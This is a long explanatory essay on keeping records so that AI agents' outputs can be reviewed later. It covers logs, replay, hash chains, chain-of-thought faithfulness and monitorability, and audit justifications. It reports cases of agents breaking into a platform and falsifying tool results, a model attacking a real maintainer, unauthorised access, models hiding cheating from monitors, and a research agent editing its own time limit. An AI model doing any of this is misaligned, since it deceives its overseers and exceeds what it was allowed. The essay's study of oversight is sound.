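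| Model and tool versions | Rerun the same system, or find other reports with the same fault | The exact model version, and the version of the program that turned scans into text |
| Retrieved documents as they then stood | Judge the agent by the rules and facts available at the time | A copy of the regulator's guidance on amended permits, with the time of download |
| Tool results | Separate a misreading from bad data | The text that the scanning program produced for page 412 |
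| Actions | See what the agent skipped and whom it contacted | Every page opened, every search, and the message to a site employee |
| Rejected alternatives | Tell a possibility that the agent dismissed from one it never considered | A note that the spill report looked late, dismissed after counting from the wrong day |
| Saved state | Restart the work just before a mistake | Everything the model had in front of it before it opened page 412, and its settings |

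The reviewer needs these items to work out how much to reverse, because the final report would look the same whether the scanning program or the agent had made the mistake. If the saved text has "10,000" where page 412 has "15,000", the program misread the page and the agent reasoned correctly from bad data. Every report that used the same version of the program is then suspect. If the saved text has "15,000", the fault lies with the agent.

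The claim that there were no other breaches needs a description of the search behind it. If the agent had noted that it checked 14 incident reports against the legal deadline, the reviewer could recheck those 14 and find the late one without rereading most of the file.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. During a long task, the software running an agent therefore periodically replaces older text with a summary that the model writes, a process called *compaction*. The record needs both the original text and each summary, because the agent then works from the summary. If a summary reduced the permits to "storage limit: 10,000 litres", every later step could follow logically from it and still be wrong.

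### Why an identical run may come out differently

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs with the same input can therefore diverge within a few words. Reusing a saved seed for the random number generator, or always taking the most probable token, removes this source of variation.

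Rounding can also make the same prompt produce different outputs. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model performs billions of sums on parallel processors, and their order can depend on the hardware, the software version and how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher, and all the later text then builds on a different word.

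Exact replay therefore requires the same model weights (the numbers it learned in training), input tokens, settings and random seed, and software that does the arithmetic in a fixed order regardless of the server's load. In practice, it usually also requires the same type of hardware. The reviewer must also feed the saved tool results back to the agent instead of letting it use the tools again, because the permit register may have changed since the original run and a second message to the site employee would reach a real person. Customers of a commercial model control few of these conditions, so they depend on the developer to preserve them.

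Many reviews don't need an exact replay. The saved output already shows what the agent wrote. To rerun the agent from an earlier point, the reviewer can give the same model the saved tokens up to there and let it continue several times. If the agent misreads the amendment in 18 of 20 runs, its other reports on amended permits probably contain the same mistake. If it does so in only one, the original error was probably due to chance.

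To test what caused the mistake, the reviewer can also make one change, such as adding a sentence saying that the regulator signed the amendment, and compare the results with those of unaltered runs. The test has to use the old model, because a newer model's behaviour may have different causes.

### Detecting changes to the log

The company that sold the agent might want to alter a log that shows its product at fault. A *tamper-evident* log makes such changes detectable. It uses a *hash function*, which turns any data into a short string called a hash. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is impractical.

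Each entry in the log includes the hash of the one before. If *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n* and *H* is the hash function, the entry's hash is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Suppose entry 212 records that the agent opened page 412, and somebody at the vendor deletes the page number. The hash of entry 212 changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 213. Updating the stored hash changes the hash of entry 213, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 214, and so on to the end of the log.

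A vendor that controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 212 onwards. The logging software should therefore regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the vendor's control, such as the client's lawyers or the regulator. The reviewer can then recalculate the chain and compare the result with the outside copy. Arranging the hashes as a tree speeds up checks of long logs, because checking one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes.

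The chain reveals changes made after an entry was written, but not whether the entry was accurate when written. An agent that can interfere with its tools could send false results to the log. The software that runs the tools should therefore write the log from outside any environment the agent can alter, and sign each entry with a cryptographic key the agent cannot read.

### Two investigations in 2026

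Two investigations in 2026 tested how much people could learn from such records. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened, as described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board.

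At first METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, METR took random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It found the agent for only three of 15 messages about the attack. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and the agent that probably wrote each of six more.

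With the fuller set, METR discovered that some agents had falsified tool results in their own transcripts, which its earlier search for deception had missed. It could also trace who had written and read particular messages, and so work out how the large joint projects had developed. A selection made by searching for known signs of a fault is therefore a poor substitute for a complete record, because the reviewer may need evidence of a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

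The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR recovered some of these from tool outputs that displayed the time, and estimated the rest. When it hid known times and tried to predict them, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes. However, the test favoured stretches with many known times, and the worst prediction was about nine hours off. METR would not have needed to do any of this if OpenAI's logs had included a timestamp for each action.

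Other gaps could not be repaired. Resets of the agents' working environments had erased some activity, and METR estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool results. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones, or changes to the message archive, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. OpenAI said that by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the archive. A hash chain with copies of its hashes stored elsewhere could have shown whether anyone had altered the archive, but it would not have exposed the falsified tool results, because they were already false when they were recorded.

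METR also could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning (the next section covers whether such reasoning is truthful), but they could not change one circumstance and see whether the model still behaved the same way.

Reading the material also took about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI gave METR for free. METR relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no person could have read so much in six days. These errors suggest that a capable AI reviewer can't be relied on to make up for a disorganised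 log.

In the second investigation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still had access to the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. During one of AISI's own security tests, the model had acted against a real software maintainer while describing that person as simulated. AISI could not tell from the transcript whether clearer information would have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore took the model's compaction summary from just before a key step, added that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test, and let the model continue.

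The model ran 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16. It continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, but in only 3 of 25 when an explicit instruction not to attack was also added. Missing information was therefore not enough to explain its behaviour.

These replays were altered. Järviniemi and colleagues rewrote parts of the original summary because it misleadingly described real people and parts of the environment as simulated. A second AI system used the original transcripts to produce the tool results, so that the model being tested could not affect anyone outside. Most models still seemed to find the setting plausible, but GPT-6 Astra suspected a simulation so often that the investigators left it out of their main analysis of the incident.

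The replays were good evidence of what the model would do with better information, but weaker evidence of what it had understood in July. They also couldn't show how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators suspected that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when this required false conclusions, but they lacked the training records to check. A reviewer who wants to prevent a fault as well as correct its results may need records from before the producer was used.

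### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower minimum than these investigations needed. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require providers, and the organisations that use these systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Article 18 also requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but that covers the system's design and testing rather than individual outputs.

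These duties were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

The Act's logging duties may not apply to the compliance agent. The Act's list includes systems intended for decisions about dismissing workers, but a tool for finding a company's legal breaches probably isn't one, even if the company later dismisses someone because of its report. If the duties did apply, the company could still delete the log after six months, half a year before the stronger model reviews the report. Article 12 also leaves open many of the details in the table above, so a system could log every step without preserving the guidance page that the agent read.

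### How long to keep the record, and who may read it

Faults can come to light more than six months after they occur. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered in August that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant set. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no other incidents as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it could not have found the January incident this way or ruled out others from the same period.

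Storage is rarely the main expense. If each compliance report has a 100-megabyte record, including scans, and storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping the records of 10,000 reports would cost about $20 a month. One copy of the model's weights is enough for every report it wrote, but somebody must also maintain hardware and software that can run the model. Developers who don't want to hand over a retired model's weights could keep a working copy and run replays when an authorised reviewer asks.

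Privacy is a stronger reason to limit retention. The compliance record contains employees' emails, and perhaps medical details from an accident report. The longer the company keeps them, the more likely they are to leak or be used for another purpose. EU data protection law also requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. But early deletion can hurt the people it is meant to protect. The dismissed manager needs the page that clears him, but may not learn of the report until months after it was written.

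A reasonable compromise is to put only the hash of each document in the hash chain and store the documents elsewhere, under shorter retention periods. The company can then delete an email without breaking the chain. It should add a random value to each document before hashing it and delete that value along with the document. Otherwise, someone could guess a short text, such as a name, and confirm the guess by comparing hashes. The company should stop deleting documents as soon as anyone challenges the report. If a finding led to a penalty or a dismissal, it should keep the documents behind that finding at least until the right to contest the finding expires.

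The organisation can also limit who reads the full record. In the AISI investigation, a few researchers at the institute and at Anthropic worked with the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive information.

A more radical proposal is to seal AI conversation logs instead of deleting them, so that nobody can read them soon but a far more capable AI eventually can. One way is to split the decryption key between organisations that promise not to combine the pieces. Another is to hide the pieces in places that are extremely hard to reach, such as random spots on the ocean floor. A third is to make decryption take far more energy than humanity now produces in a decade. The proposal is partly meant to serve the AI systems' own interests, since a later AI might be able to use the logs to continue their existence.

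Sealing has drawbacks for reviewing outputs. A log that nobody can open for decades won't help the manager get his job back, and whoever can finally open it may decide that the contents aren't worth the energy. Organisations may also break their promises or lose their pieces of the key.

A milder version would suit the compliance case better. Cryptographers can split a key into three pieces so that any two open the record but one alone reveals nothing. The company, the regulator and a representative of the employees could each hold a piece. The company then could not read the employees' emails in the record on its own, or block a review by refusing to cooperate.

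## Preserving the reasoning that produced the answer

The log does not show why the compliance agent disregarded the permit on page 412, but the reason may be in the agent's *reasoning trace*, the text a model generates as it works toward its final answer. Suppose the trace reads: "p. 412, no signature visible, treat as draft. Same for p. 388. Limit stays 10,000." The reviewer now knows to recheck anything that depends on page 388.

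Developers train models to write traces, also called *chains of thought*, mainly because this improves the final answers. Traces can also help a reviewer, but this is a by-product and depends on three properties. A trace is *faithful* if it contains the considerations that changed the answer, *complete* if it covers the steps that mattered, and *legible* if a reviewer can read it. The note about page 412 would be unfaithful if the agent had concluded there was a breach because a consultant's email said so, then found reasons for it afterwards. It would be incomplete if the agent had also compared the permit's dates without writing that down.

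*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write plausible reasons for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, although the words don't reflect it. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Each fault needs its own test. The table also includes a completeness test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the legibility scale that Davies and Bearman recommend.

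| Possible fault | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons written to fit an answer | Add a hint that changes the answer | The trace does not mention the hint |
| Words that play no part in the answer | Cut the trace short or insert a mistake, then let the model finish | The answer stays the same |
| Information hidden in the wording | Reword the trace but keep its meaning | The model's performance drops |
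| Missing steps | Set a problem with few valid solutions and ask a second model which one the first used | The second model cannot tell |
| Unreadable text | Rate it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | A low rating |

### The hint test

The most common test of faithfulness is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

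*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in a previous conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the reasoning traces and judged whether they acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

The written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no strong relationship to model size. Traces acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to the model's own earlier answer. The lower rate is a concern for long agent tasks, in which a model often works from its own earlier conclusions.

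These percentages depend heavily on how the tester counts an acknowledgement. On the same cases, a method that combined keyword matching with three other judging models gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, against Young's 74.8%, and Young attributes part of the gap to more explicit hints. A model that wavers between options may also switch by chance. The test is therefore better for comparing models under the same conditions than for estimating how often traces leave out an influence in ordinary work.

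Young also compared the traces with the final answers using keywords alone, a cruder method, and found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A reviewer who had only that model's answers would have seen no mention of the hints, which is a strong reason to keep the trace even though it is imperfect.

A reviewer of the compliance report can adapt the test by removing a suspected influence instead of adding one. Suppose the agent reports the third breach in 19 of 20 replays when the consultant's email is in the file, and in 4 of 20 when it isn't. The email clearly affected the result, so if none of the traces mention it, the reviewer should not trust this agent's traces to reveal similar influences in other reports.

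### When the trace leaves something out

A trace that omits an influence may still describe other parts of the reasoning accurately. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests do not distinguish unfaithful traces from incomplete ones. A model performs many calculations in parallel, so any short written account must omit most of them.

To separate the two faults, they generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint, counting only responses that followed it. If *n* responses followed the hint and *c* of their traces mentioned it, the chance is

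1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor hint and 16 traces, this chance was close to 90% for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the two others. When the hint was a marked answer option or a line of data about the question, extra traces made little difference.

The 90% figure offers limited reassurance. If each trace independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention 81% of the time. The original record contains only one trace, so the reviewer would usually find no mention of the hint. The result better supports replaying the old model several times, because a later trace may mention a consideration that the original left out.

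Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint could affect the answer by changing the rest of the trace. In the compliance case, the consultant's email might lead the agent to read every ambiguous document as evidence of a breach. The trace would contain those readings but not their common cause. A reviewer who finds several doubtful readings that all support the same conclusion should look for an influence missing from the trace.

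For some reviews, a trace only has to help the reviewer detect a particular fault. Researchers call this broader property *monitorability*, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents two case studies showing that faithfulness and monitorability do not always occur together. In one, a monitoring model could tell when a hint from an authority had changed an answer, but the researchers could not isolate a compact cause in seven analyses of the answering model's internal activity. In the other, on software vulnerabilities, they found internal activity that influenced the answers, but a monitor that had the correct answer did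 no better than one that always guessed the more common result.

OpenAI measures monitorability by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about the first model's work. The score multiplies the monitor's accuracy when the true answer is yes by its accuracy when the true answer is no, so a monitor that always answers yes scores zero. Monitors that could read the reasoning trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

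GPT-6 Astra's traces were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. However, in one set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, even Astra's long traces gave reasons that seemed independent of the opinion, although it had shifted the answers. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's. A reviewer should therefore compare the trace with the final answer, since either may include an influence that the other omits.

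### Why long calculations leave better evidence

Most language models are *transformers*, which process text through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of earlier ones. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A calculation with too many successive steps for one pass through the stack must therefore go through the written trace.

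Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turn this argument into a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest calculation a model can perform between readable points, counting only steps that must happen one after another. For example, adding eight numbers has a depth of three because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair.

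For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the paper calculates an upper limit of 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* elementary operations, such as additions, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum length, the limit is 11,662. This does not mean the model can carry out thousands of steps of legal reasoning without writing them out. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the limit. In a *recurrent* network, which passes internal results directly from one token to the next, the limit grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. A model that reasons by feeding its internal states back to itself, without turning them into words, could hide much longer calculations still.

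In the compliance case, suppose the agent had to work out the amount of solvent on site each day from 40 deliveries and withdrawals. Unless it used a calculator, it probably had to write down intermediate totals, which the reviewer can check. Deciding that page 412 looked like a draft takes far less work, and the agent could have done it without writing anything. The trace is therefore least reliable for quick judgements like the one that produced the false finding.

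Experiments support this distinction. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that monitorability in a set of tests called MonitorBench was lower when a planted cue mainly affected the final response than when an added condition shaped the intermediate reasoning. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks GPT-6 Astra a factual question and tells it to think about anything else. The reasoning trace describes sunlight on a wooden desk, but the answer is correct.

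The range of tasks that models can do without writing out their steps is growing quickly. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that Astra could solve, without written working, competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in AISI's own account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

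Greater depth may explain only part of this. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a related measure had grown only slowly across open-weight models in recent years. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to some design changes and to stronger base models, which are models trained only to predict text. It predicts that traces will become harder to monitor as models improve. News reports also suggested that Astra passes text through the same layers repeatedly, which would allow more unwritten reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI had not fully confirmed this.

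A reviewer therefore needs test results for the exact version of the model that produced the answer. If that version can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down, the reviewer should give less weight to the absence of a consideration from the trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that recent models can also sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct them to.

### Traces that are hard to read

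Some traces drift from ordinary language into compressed or unusual wording. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI incident report that printed plain-language interpretations beside excerpts from agents' traces, presumably because readers would have struggled to read the originals. The 0-to-4 scale in the table measures this drift. Researchers calibrate a language model against human ratings, then use it to rate the traces. It rates only readability, so a clear but false trace can still score 4.

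*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether other models can use a model's reasoning trace by giving weaker models progressively longer opening sections of a stronger model's trace and recording how their accuracy changes. Across 84,396 traces from 12 models, leading open models did relatively poorly on such measures, probably because their training mainly rewards correct final answers. A trace can lead its own model to the right answer without being useful to other readers.

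A more capable reviewer can probably decipher more of this text, but it may still misread shorthand that meant something only to the model that wrote it. The reviewer can test its interpretation by replacing the shorthand with plain words and letting the original model continue from there. If the model's behaviour changes, the interpretation may be wrong, or the shorthand may have carried extra information. The record should keep the original text beside any translation, since the translation may contain mistakes.

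### Raw traces and summaries

Many customers never receive the raw trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries, while Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw text. Google displays the full text in one of its tools, but its API returns only a cryptographically signed code.

A summary is easier to read and may be enough for a manager who wants to know how the agent approached the file. But in the compliance case it might read, "The agent reviewed the permits and applied the storage limit." This is accurate but omits the missing signature and page 388, so the reviewer can't tell how far the mistake spread. A summary may also remove expressions of doubt, such as "I haven't checked the date", that would have led the reviewer to the weak point. If a second model wrote the summary, an odd statement could be that model's mistake instead of the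 producer's.

A reviewer with only a summary also can't reword the original trace, insert a mistake into it, or restart the model from an exact point in its reasoning. Outside researchers then have to rely on the developer's own tests of faithfulness. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer published a comprehensive set of such tests.

How much the raw text adds depends on the reader. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites an experiment by Algaba and colleagues in which monitors tried to predict whether answers were correct. How much summaries and traces added varied substantially with how strong the monitor was and whether it could see the original question. Even if today's monitors gain little from raw traces, that would be a poor reason to delete the traces before a stronger reviewer can read them.

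Developers have good reasons to withhold traces. Competitors can train their own models on them, and a trace may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. Several developers have already shared raw traces with METR under agreed terms, in a pilot assessment of their internal models.

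A customer who receives only a summary could ask the developer to keep the raw trace and supply its hash when the agent delivers the report. A qualified reviewer could later read the trace and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. The original contract has to require this, because the developer may otherwise have deleted the trace by the time anyone disputes the report.

### Rewarding a trace for looking good

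Rewarding models for the clear and careful traces reviewers want may teach the models to stop disclosing the checks they skipped. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader marks down a trace that contains "I haven't checked whether this amendment is signed." The model can earn a higher score by checking the signature, or by still skipping the check and leaving out the sentence. If the grader can't tell the difference, training may favour whichever is easier to learn.

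In 2025 OpenAI found that models can learn to hide their intentions. It used a second model to check reasoning traces for signs of cheating on programming tasks, and some traces stated the plan to cheat openly. Light use of this monitor in training improved behaviour, but under stronger pressure the models kept cheating and stopped writing about it, so the monitor detected less cheating than there was. This *obfuscation* is especially harmful to later review because it removes evidence that a reviewer could use to find the fault.

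Developers can apply this pressure by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI discovered graders had seen traces during the training of some of its recent models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out harder-to-measure effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models. These incidents suggest that a little accidental grading need not ruin a trace, but they don't show how much grading a developer could safely apply on purpose.

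The usual compromise is to leave the trace alone and train only the final account. Graders can reward the agent for naming the permit it relied on, stating what it did not check, and writing clearly, as long as they never see the trace. People then get a readable account, and the reviewer can compare it with a rougher trace that no grader rewarded for looking careful. The next section describes what the account should contain.

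*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude's reasoning before it answers may be exploratory but should reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour. It also warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals. A reviewer therefore can't treat this aim as evidence that a particular trace is faithful, but outside testers can use it as a standard for judging the model.

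Leaving the trace ungraded does not fully protect it. The same model writes the trace and the final account, so habits it learns in the account may spread to the trace. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both make models better at controlling what they write in their traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, recommends that developers consider how all their development decisions affect traces, including those made for other reasons.

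It may be possible to reward a trace for being informative without rewarding it for looking good. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward *mutual information* between the trace and the model's output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the model is equally likely to output "breach" or "no breach", a trace that always reveals which one it outputs provides one bit of information, and an unrelated trace provides none. No monitor judges whether the reasoning looks acceptable, so the model has less incentive to hide a fault.

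The method improved monitorability in three models whose traces the researchers had deliberately made less informative. In other models, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and the traces more relevant to the final answer. But a trace can predict an answer without explaining it. For example, a trace that reads "I will report a storage breach" predicts the third finding perfectly but doesn't explain why the agent disregarded page 412. Before using the method on a compliance agent, a developer should repeat the hint tests and check that the actual influences appear in the traces more often.

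## Writing the justification so that its errors show

The company's lawyers act on the agent's report, not on its reasoning trace. For each finding, the report gives a *justification*, in which the producer of an answer explains the grounds for it to a reader after doing the work. The agent writes its trace while it is still working out the answer, but when it writes the justification it already has a conclusion to defend and can choose which grounds to mention.

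### The temptation to persuade

A tidy account can hide the decisions that produced a result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a scientific paper stating that the researchers "removed outliers". The phrase does not reveal which measurements they counted as errors, or why. An agent's result can hide more. In tests of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research, some experiments ran past their time limit. Instead of making them faster, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A write-up of the results could omit this and still be accurate in every sentence.

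In auditing, *stylization* means shaping working papers to suit the person who will review them. The term comes from a 1997 framework by Rich, Solomon and Trotman. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman, 2005) found strong evidence of it among public-sector auditors. Seniors and managers believed that different reviewers cared about different things, and they adapted both the presentation and the content of their papers. They were less aware that their own subordinates did the same when preparing papers for them.

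Stylization can begin before the writing does, so a justification may accurately summarize a one-sided search for evidence. Duh, Lin and Liao (2016), in *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance*, asked 78 auditors whether a client's explanation could account for a change in the amount its customers owed. Some knew that their supervisor tended to trust clients' explanations, and others knew that theirs was sceptical. Those with a sceptical supervisor rated the explanation as less likely to be adequate. If they expected a face-to-face review, they also looked for more evidence against it and less in its favour. Review by email narrowed the difference in the evidence the two groups gathered, but not in their judgements.

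The lawyers in the compliance case invited such a search when they asked which laws the company broke, because that wording implies that it broke some. They should have asked whether it broke any. They also shouldn't tell the agent who will review the report or what that person expects to read.

A long justification does not mean that the evidence is strong. In *Justification of Decisions in Auditing*, Koonce, Anderson and Marchant (1995) found that auditors wrote more justifications when their evidence was inconsistent or missing than when it supported them.

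### Why listing all the evidence can backfire

An obvious remedy is to make writers record the evidence on both sides, but this may not improve their judgement. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, asked auditors to judge how well a company's *control environment*, meaning its management's attitudes and the way it organised and supervised its staff, would prevent fraud. Some wrote *supporting* memos, which gave evidence for their own conclusion. Others wrote *balanced* memos, which gave the important evidence for and against. A third group wrote *component* memos, which gave the evidence on both sides for each part of the control environment in turn. The component memos were the most thorough, but the auditors who wrote them rated the controls more favourably than the other two groups did, even though the case was based on a company that had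 suffered fraud.

*The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure*, a follow-up by Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis, explains why. It paired 54 auditors who wrote memos with 54 more senior auditors who reviewed them. The case file contained 126 pieces of evidence. Everyone rated ten features of the company from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely). The table gives the average ratings for the four features that were serious weaknesses.

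| Type of memo | Pieces of evidence recorded | Favourable pieces | Author's rating of the weaknesses | Reviewer's rating of the weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 21.0 | 7.9 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
| Balanced | 27.9 | 14.6 | 3.94 | 3.92 |
| Component | 51.9 | 33.4 | 5.61 | 4.60 |

Component memos contained about 18 unfavourable pieces of evidence, against about 13 in each of the other groups. But they also contained far more favourable ones, and each warning probably carried less weight in the longer list. Even a company with fraud usually has more good features than bad, so going through it part by part turns up a lot of reassuring evidence. All three groups rated the company's real strengths similarly, so the other two weren't simply harsher about everything.

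The supporting memos did as well as the balanced ones, but this is weak evidence in favour of one-sided accounts. More than half of their evidence was unfavourable, so most of the memo writers had probably already recognised the weaknesses. The experiment therefore shows little about what happens when an author sets out to support a wrong conclusion, as the compliance agent did in its third finding.

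These results suggest that AI outputs should name the strongest contrary evidence rather than list every point on each side. A reviewer could easily overlook page 412 if it were item 37 in a list of 52.

### How reviewers respond to slanted accounts

Reviewers have some defence against slanted papers. In an experiment reported in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions* (Tan and Yip-Ow, 2001), auditors reviewed a memo whose author concluded either that a client's major customer would pay its debt or that it wouldn't. Some memos presented the evidence neutrally, while others emphasised the evidence that fitted the conclusion and played down the rest. The auditors relied less on the author's conclusion when the memo was slanted.

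This suspicion is useful, but it doesn't tell the reviewer whether there is an error or where it is. If a producer oversells a sound finding, a reviewer who has learned to distrust that tone may overturn the finding. Persuasive writing can therefore cause false reversals as well as prevent correct ones.

Expecting stylization also has mixed effects. *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers* (Tan and Trotman, 2003) studied how well reviewers detected wrong conclusions and faulty documentation when preparers might have taken more care over one than the other. The reviewers' expectations helped them in some conditions and hindered them in others, depending on their rank, their sensitivity to stylization and what the preparer had emphasised. For example, a reviewer who expects careless page references might spend the time correcting them and accept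 a conclusion that doesn't follow. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (Harding, Hughes and Trotman, 2005) found reviewers overconfident in their judgements about errors, so they may also not realise how much they miss.

It is safer to put the weak point where the reviewer will see it than to rely on the reviewer's suspicion.

### Showing people an agent's assumptions

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three user studies that tried to do this with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent normally displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

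In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm gave the agent several tasks and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one, and only three of those participants noticed. During another task, a participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

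The second study, also with 12 people, compared three ways of summarising finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, and a short text explained the answer with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed what a correct answer required, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, followed by the assumptions behind the answer. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The specification also took the longest to review, nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

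People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with the compliance report. A competent lawyer would also have "read the tank logs, identified the permit limit, compared the two," but the agent used the wrong limit.

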